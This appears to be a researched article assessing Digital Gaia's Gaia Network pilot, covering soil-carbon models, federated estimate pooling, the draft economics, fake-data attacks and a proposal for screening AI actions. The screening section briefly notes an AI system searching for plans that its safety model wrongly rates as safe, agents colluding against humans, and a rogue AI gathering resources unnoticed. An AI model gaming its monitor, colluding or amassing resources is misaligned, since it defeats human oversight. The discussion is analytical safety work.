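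The satellite data in the Savimbo demonstration could serve as a partial check. Satellites can show that a forest has gone, but directly measuring carbon deep in the soil takes soil samples, which are expensive. According to Bittner, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of nature-based solutions on soil health in sub-Saharan Africa*, farmers there can't afford accurate soil tests. Even a few good tests on randomly chosen farms would help a lot, because the model could use them to estimate the bias in other farmers' reports.

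### Soil and farm models in 2025 and 2026

Fangorn's general approach still looks fairly sound. Bittner and colleagues reviewed models that simulate soil processes, AI models that learn from data or expert knowledge, and models of whole farm systems. They found hybrids of data, physics and knowledge promising, and Fangorn was an attempt at something similar. They also concluded that no single practice suits every farm, which supports Digital Gaia's preference for local models. But priors from the literature can be very vague. For example, estimates of soil erosion on Ethiopian arable land range from 42 to 300 tonnes per hectare per year, partly because conditions vary and partly because erosion is hard to measure.

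NASA's agricultural digital twin couples an existing model of water on and in the land with DSSAT, an established crop model, and adds satellite observations. Much like Digital Gaia's copilot, it is meant to help farmers assess risk and improve their yields while leaving the decisions to them. But while NASA started from existing models, Digital Gaia had GPT-4 help write a new one. That approach is more flexible but needs more testing.

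Another approach uses foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *From General to Specialized* (2025) evaluates such models on identifying crops, tracking their growth stages and estimating yields. They could help a system like Fangorn, for instance by recognising Ada's cover crop in satellite images. But their estimates, like tree counts from satellite images, don't establish the baseline, so the models wouldn't replace a causal model.

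Researchers have made more progress on sharing estimates without sharing data. *FedHB* (Kim and Hospedales, 2025) describes a method in which a shared higher-level variable governs each participant's local model, much as the regional mean does for the two farms. *BFI* (Pazira, 2026) presents a software package for several common kinds of regression. Each centre sends a server its best estimates and their curvature, which measures how precisely the data determine them, and the server combines them. Pazira compared the results with an analysis of all the raw data together. The same comparison on a few consenting farms would be a good test of Fangorn's pooling and would show whether the nodes were counting any evidence twice.

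## How far did the pilot test the Gaia Network idea?

The pilot may have shown that Digital Gaia's models were useful to some early users, but it left most of the Gaia Network idea untested. Kaufmann reported a success without giving figures, and the company hadn't finished the parts of the design that would reward contributors and catch false data.

### Why Kaufmann expected the network to grow

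Kaufmann described the pilot in the comments under the December 2023 post, replying to a reader he addressed as Steven. Steven had tried to read everything the post linked to but still couldn't think of an example of how the network would help. He asked for a story, even an invented one, about a specific person trying to build a specific AI tool and running into a cost that the network would remove. He added that it would be even better if a real developer confirmed that this cost was a central problem.

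Kaufmann answered with Digital Gaia's own experience of how costly it is to convince a donor or credit buyer that a project has worked. The example is real, but it comes from the person proposing the solution. Another reply, apparently Leventov's, described an invented start-up with a family menu app that wants to sell anonymised data to hedge funds, but has to negotiate with each fund separately and doesn't know what to charge. The network would find buyers and a fair price.

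Kaufmann expected growth to happen in this order:

1. Farmers benefit from the first day, using models based on published science and field reports. They can justify their claims to outsiders without handing over private data.
2. Their updated estimates improve the models for later users. As farms join, margins of error shrink, and the estimates become easier to verify because several sources mostly agree.
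3. The remaining uncertainty gives scientists a reason to refine the models and run experiments.
4. The models spread to adjacent industries. Indoor farms and greenhouses were already interested, Kaufmann wrote, and would need models of energy use, which could then lead to uses in manufacturing.

This argument is attractive mainly because it doesn't need a large network at the start. The later stages are shakier. If many farms start from the same published estimate, their results will partly agree for that reason alone. Scientists also need someone to pay for their experiments. In the primer, *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann suggests that foundations could fund the research that would reduce uncertainty most, but they would need the network's accounting system to identify that research.

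Leventov conceded in the same discussion that a network with few models would offer little or no reason to join, though he wanted some work on a shared protocol to start early in case advanced AI arrived soon. He preferred to start with separate applications, which is compatible with Kaufmann's argument, since the first farmers are supposed to benefit from their own models. But this means that satisfied first users are evidence only for the farm software, and evidence for the network would have to come from later users who did better because others had joined before them.

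### What Kaufmann reported about the pilot

Kaufmann said the pilot, presumably the Savimbo demonstration, had validated the immediate benefit to farmers and the improvement from sharing estimates. He wrote that it worked so well its users kept calling to ask for a production-ready version.

The public accounts don't include the number of farms, the accuracy of the forecasts or a comparison of shared estimates with estimates made for each farm alone. Kaufmann and Leventov also offered a longer write-up and a video walkthrough, so some of these figures may exist.

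The calls are some evidence of demand, because people rarely ask a supplier for software they found useless. But Kaufmann doesn't say who called, or whether they were willing to pay. A conservation project might also want an assessment because it impresses donors, whether or not it is accurate.

The benefit of sharing is much harder to establish. In the earlier example of two farms, evidence from Farm A reduced the uncertainty of Farm B's estimate from 0.42 to 0.34. To test whether this helps, you could estimate the gains of many farms like B with and without the other farm's evidence, measure the true gains later and compare the squared errors. Suppose the later measurements are perfect and each pair of farms is in a different region. Under the example's assumptions, you would need about 80 pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With ten pairs, sharing would look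 worse than not sharing about one time in six, even though it helps on average. The December 2023 post says only that Savimbo manages "several" projects, though each could include many farms.

Digital Gaia also wrote the models itself, so it could make sure they used compatible terms. On an open network, strangers would have to make their models compatible. The consortium of organisations and individuals behind the Gaia Network addressed this in an unfinished working draft. It expected that a market alone might achieve compatibility only very slowly, and it suggested central "science hubs" that would offer reference models and combine estimates.

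### The unfinished parts

Kaufmann acknowledged that Digital Gaia hadn't fully implemented or validated two important parts of the design, the free-energy-based economics and the trust models. He thought a small, controlled pilot could do without them, which seems reasonable. Fangorn also wasn't ready for production because of a lack of funds. The consortium's draft, which seems to date from around December 2023, still includes the goal of deciding what a proof of concept would need to include.

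According to the draft, people would be paid for useful information. A node would calculate how much a new dataset lowered its free energy and record that amount as the dataset's value. Buyers and sellers would then agree on prices in a unit called FERN. A buyer that kept receiving bad data from a seller would learn to offer that seller less.

One difficulty, which the draft acknowledges, is that the value of information depends on when it arrives. Suppose a node starts with a regional estimate of 1.0 ± 0.5 and receives Farm A's evidence, which has an uncertainty of 0.36. On average, evidence this precise would lower the node's free energy by about 1.4. Equally precise evidence from another farm a day later would lower it by only about 0.4, because Farm A's evidence would already have reduced the node's uncertainty. Two farmers who took equally good soil samples could therefore earn very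 different amounts.

Leventov had a broader worry about credit assignment, or working out which contribution caused an improvement. In a passage of the draft that appears to be his, he wrote that he was "quite certain" that trading FERN alone wouldn't solve this, and that he expected a solution to take complicated engineering in each field. The draft also leaves open how to divide credit when several pieces of information spread through the network at once.

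### Could the network resist false data?

Kaufmann and Leventov argue that the network would withstand bad contributions. Their argument assumes that participants can filter these out using trust models, which estimate how reliable each contributor is.

Suppose ten honest farms report an average soil carbon gain of 1.0, and a company that sells a soil additive registers 30 fake farms that report 2.0. If every report gets the same weight, the pooled estimate is 1.75. The append-only record preserves the honest reports, but a newcomer can't tell from it which reports are honest. To keep the error below 0.1, a node would have to give each fake farm less than 4% of the weight it gives an honest one.

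The primer suggests several ways to set these weights. A node could add up the credit that others have given a contributor, but the fake farms could give credit to one another. It could also study the links between contributors, check their credentials or have a third party verify the data. Ada's node could also test contributions against her own harvests. That would work fairly well for maize yields, which she learns every year, but badly for soil carbon, which changes slowly, and worse for a baseline that nobody can observe. An attacker could also send good data for years before sending bad data.

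In a reply under the primer, one of the network's proposers said the mechanisms for modelling trust and detecting collusion didn't exist yet, and called them "a research bet". He thought they were achievable because the design was compatible with Eric Drexler's principles for preventing collusion between AI systems, though he said those principles also needed more validation.

A small pilot with cooperative partners gave outsiders little reason to attack, so it couldn't show how well the network would withstand attacks. It could still have tested whether the model detected exaggeration, because the projects reported some of their own data and stood to gain from a good assessment. Independent visits could have checked those reports, but Kaufmann and Leventov don't report such a test.

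### From farm advice to screening AI systems

In the primer, Kaufmann's approach to AI safety relies on "decision engines", programs that use the Gaia Network to compare plans. A farmer might use one to choose seeds, and a food company might use one to choose investments across its suppliers. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had proposed an "AI scientist", a probabilistic model of the world that would check every high-stakes action before an AI agent took it. Kaufmann argues that decision engines connected to the network could together perform these checks.

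He expects nearly everything to carry over: the models, the simulations of an action's effects, the estimates of uncertainty, and the preferences and safety limits that users have already entered for their own purposes. This is why he called AI safety a fringe benefit.

However, a safety system would need much more than a collection of good land models. Suppose an AI system that buys for a food company proposes that 10,000 farms switch to the same strain of maize. The main danger is a disease that has a 1% chance each year of destroying that strain everywhere. The farms will probably have five good years in a row. A model that treats the farms as independent would count 50,000 successful harvests and rate the strain as very safe, although the data cover only five years without the disease. Kaufmann wants the simulations to include dependencies like this, but someone has to know about the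 disease and put it in the model.

An AI system might also search for plans that the model wrongly rates as safe, a problem that doesn't arise when modeling Ada's soil. And a warning helps only if some person or institution can stop the action. Fangorn's advice left the decision to the farmer, so the demonstration didn't have to deal with either problem.

Kaufmann and Leventov also warn that their open network, by rewarding people for building better agents, could add to the pressure to turn those agents into general AI systems, which might then collude against humans. They regard this as a possible extra risk compared with the Open Agency Architecture. But they argue that even an incomplete network would make it harder for a rogue AI to gather resources unnoticed, because the network is transparent, though only if much of the economy ran through it.

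### An experiment with simulated cars

Kaufmann's later work tested part of the screening idea. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, simulated a highway with 24 cars, 12 of which drove aggressively by default. The researchers gave either four or all 12 of these cars a "gatekeeper", a program that could switch its car to a defensive style. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, looking ten steps ahead, and calculated a risk score:

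risk = Σ γᵗ × E[loss at step t]

The loss was higher for crashes, driving too close to other cars and missing the target speed. The discount factor γ determined the weight given to later steps. Gatekeepers averaged their scores with those of nearby cars, so one car might slow down because of a danger to its neighbours.

The researchers ran each configuration 1,200 times. When all 12 cars had gatekeepers, crashes in the first half of the simulation were about as rare as under constant defensive driving, but they then became more common. Around step 25, the average loss was clearly lower than when all 12 cars kept to either driving style throughout. When only four cars had gatekeepers, there were slightly fewer crashes than when none did. The researchers described the safety benefits as significant even when few cars had gatekeepers, which seems to overstate the four-car result.

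This is reasonable evidence that looking ahead and intervening can help when the simulation is good. The gatekeepers could observe everything relevant, and the researchers assumed that the loss captured what mattered. This let them drop the uncertainty terms, which they acknowledged made the score the same as ordinary discounted expected utility. The experiment, which used no farm data, therefore didn't test whether free energy improves on standard methods, or whether a network could learn a good enough model from scattered and sometimes false reports.

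### The Mexican farm scenario

Digital Gaia imagined a network much larger than its pilot. Its paper *A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* describes Fatima, who leads a community farm in Mexico and struggles with scarce fertiliser and volatile maize prices. (The "metacrisis" is the idea that ecological, technological and political dangers reinforce one another.) Her farm's node, one of 600 million in the network's agricultural section, runs on her community's mobile devices.

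Alice, the local agronomist, notices that some of Fatima's traditional maize grows very well in poor soil. The network compares the data with every plant and soil model ever published and suggests that bacteria on the plant's roots are taking nitrogen from the air. Soil samples and a genetic analysis confirm this. Other farmers hear about the maize through the network and buy seeds. Paula, a plant scientist, then transfers the bacteria to other varieties, and fertiliser use on maize falls by half worldwide.

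The story follows Kaufmann's growth argument closely, from a farmer's own benefit to shared estimates and new research. Digital Gaia called it a concrete scenario that would be feasible in the mid-2020s. That is a weaker claim than predicting it would happen, but the scenario is still very far from the pilot. Even a pilot with 100 farms would have to double more than 22 times to reach 600 million. The maize discovery also needs a very broad library of models, but GaiaHub's only available lab covered indoor hemp.

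### What happened after the pilot

In January 2024, the primer listed Fangorn as "coming soon". That month, Lerner Nesbitt and Kaufmann (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Transform Climate Action*, described a future in which networks of digital twins (continually updated models of real places and systems) guide farming and conservation. Their account was more cautious than the Mexican scenario. They wrote that much of this had yet to be shown to be feasible and valuable in the field. They also listed Kaufmann as Digital Gaia's chief technology officer, which supports the title given for him in the directory.

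Their case studies don't include Digital Gaia, perhaps because Kaufmann didn't want to promote his own company. They do include Agremo, which analyses drone and phone images of fields, and Sentient Hubs, which makes trade forecasts that ports were using to plan infrastructure. Farms had adopted Agremo on more than 440,000 acres. The primer names Sentient Hubs among the network's existing building blocks, so at least one of those building blocks already had users. This fits Leventov's preference for starting with separate applications, but it doesn't show that those users would gain anything from a shared protocol.

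The latest dated sign of Digital Gaia's activity seems to be a session on AI and climate on 29 October 2024, mentioned in Trellis' profile of Harvey. Trellis' *Smart Solutions for a Climate-Positive Future* describes the session as a sponsored event that the law firm Cooley created without Trellis' input. A lack of later news doesn't show that Digital Gaia closed, since a small company can keep working without attracting any. There is no clear sign that it released a production version of Fangorn.

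In December 2023, Kaufmann and Leventov promised a complete paper on the network "soon". The car study, from February 2025, cites only their two forum posts for the Gaia protocol, so the paper probably hadn't appeared by then. The study lists Kaufmann at a different organisation, Primordia Co. in Portugal, but he may still have been at Digital Gaia as well.

Two of his co-authors were at Gaia Lab, which has continued with similar ideas. ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab*, a wiki entry last updated in July 2025, describes a decentralised research group that wants to build a safe global network of world models and reduce catastrophic risks from misaligned AI agents. It isn't clear whether Kaufmann has a role there. ErUM-Data-Hub's *GAIA Lab*, an entry from March 2025, expands the name as "General AI Agents" and gives the aim as safe and beneficial general AI.
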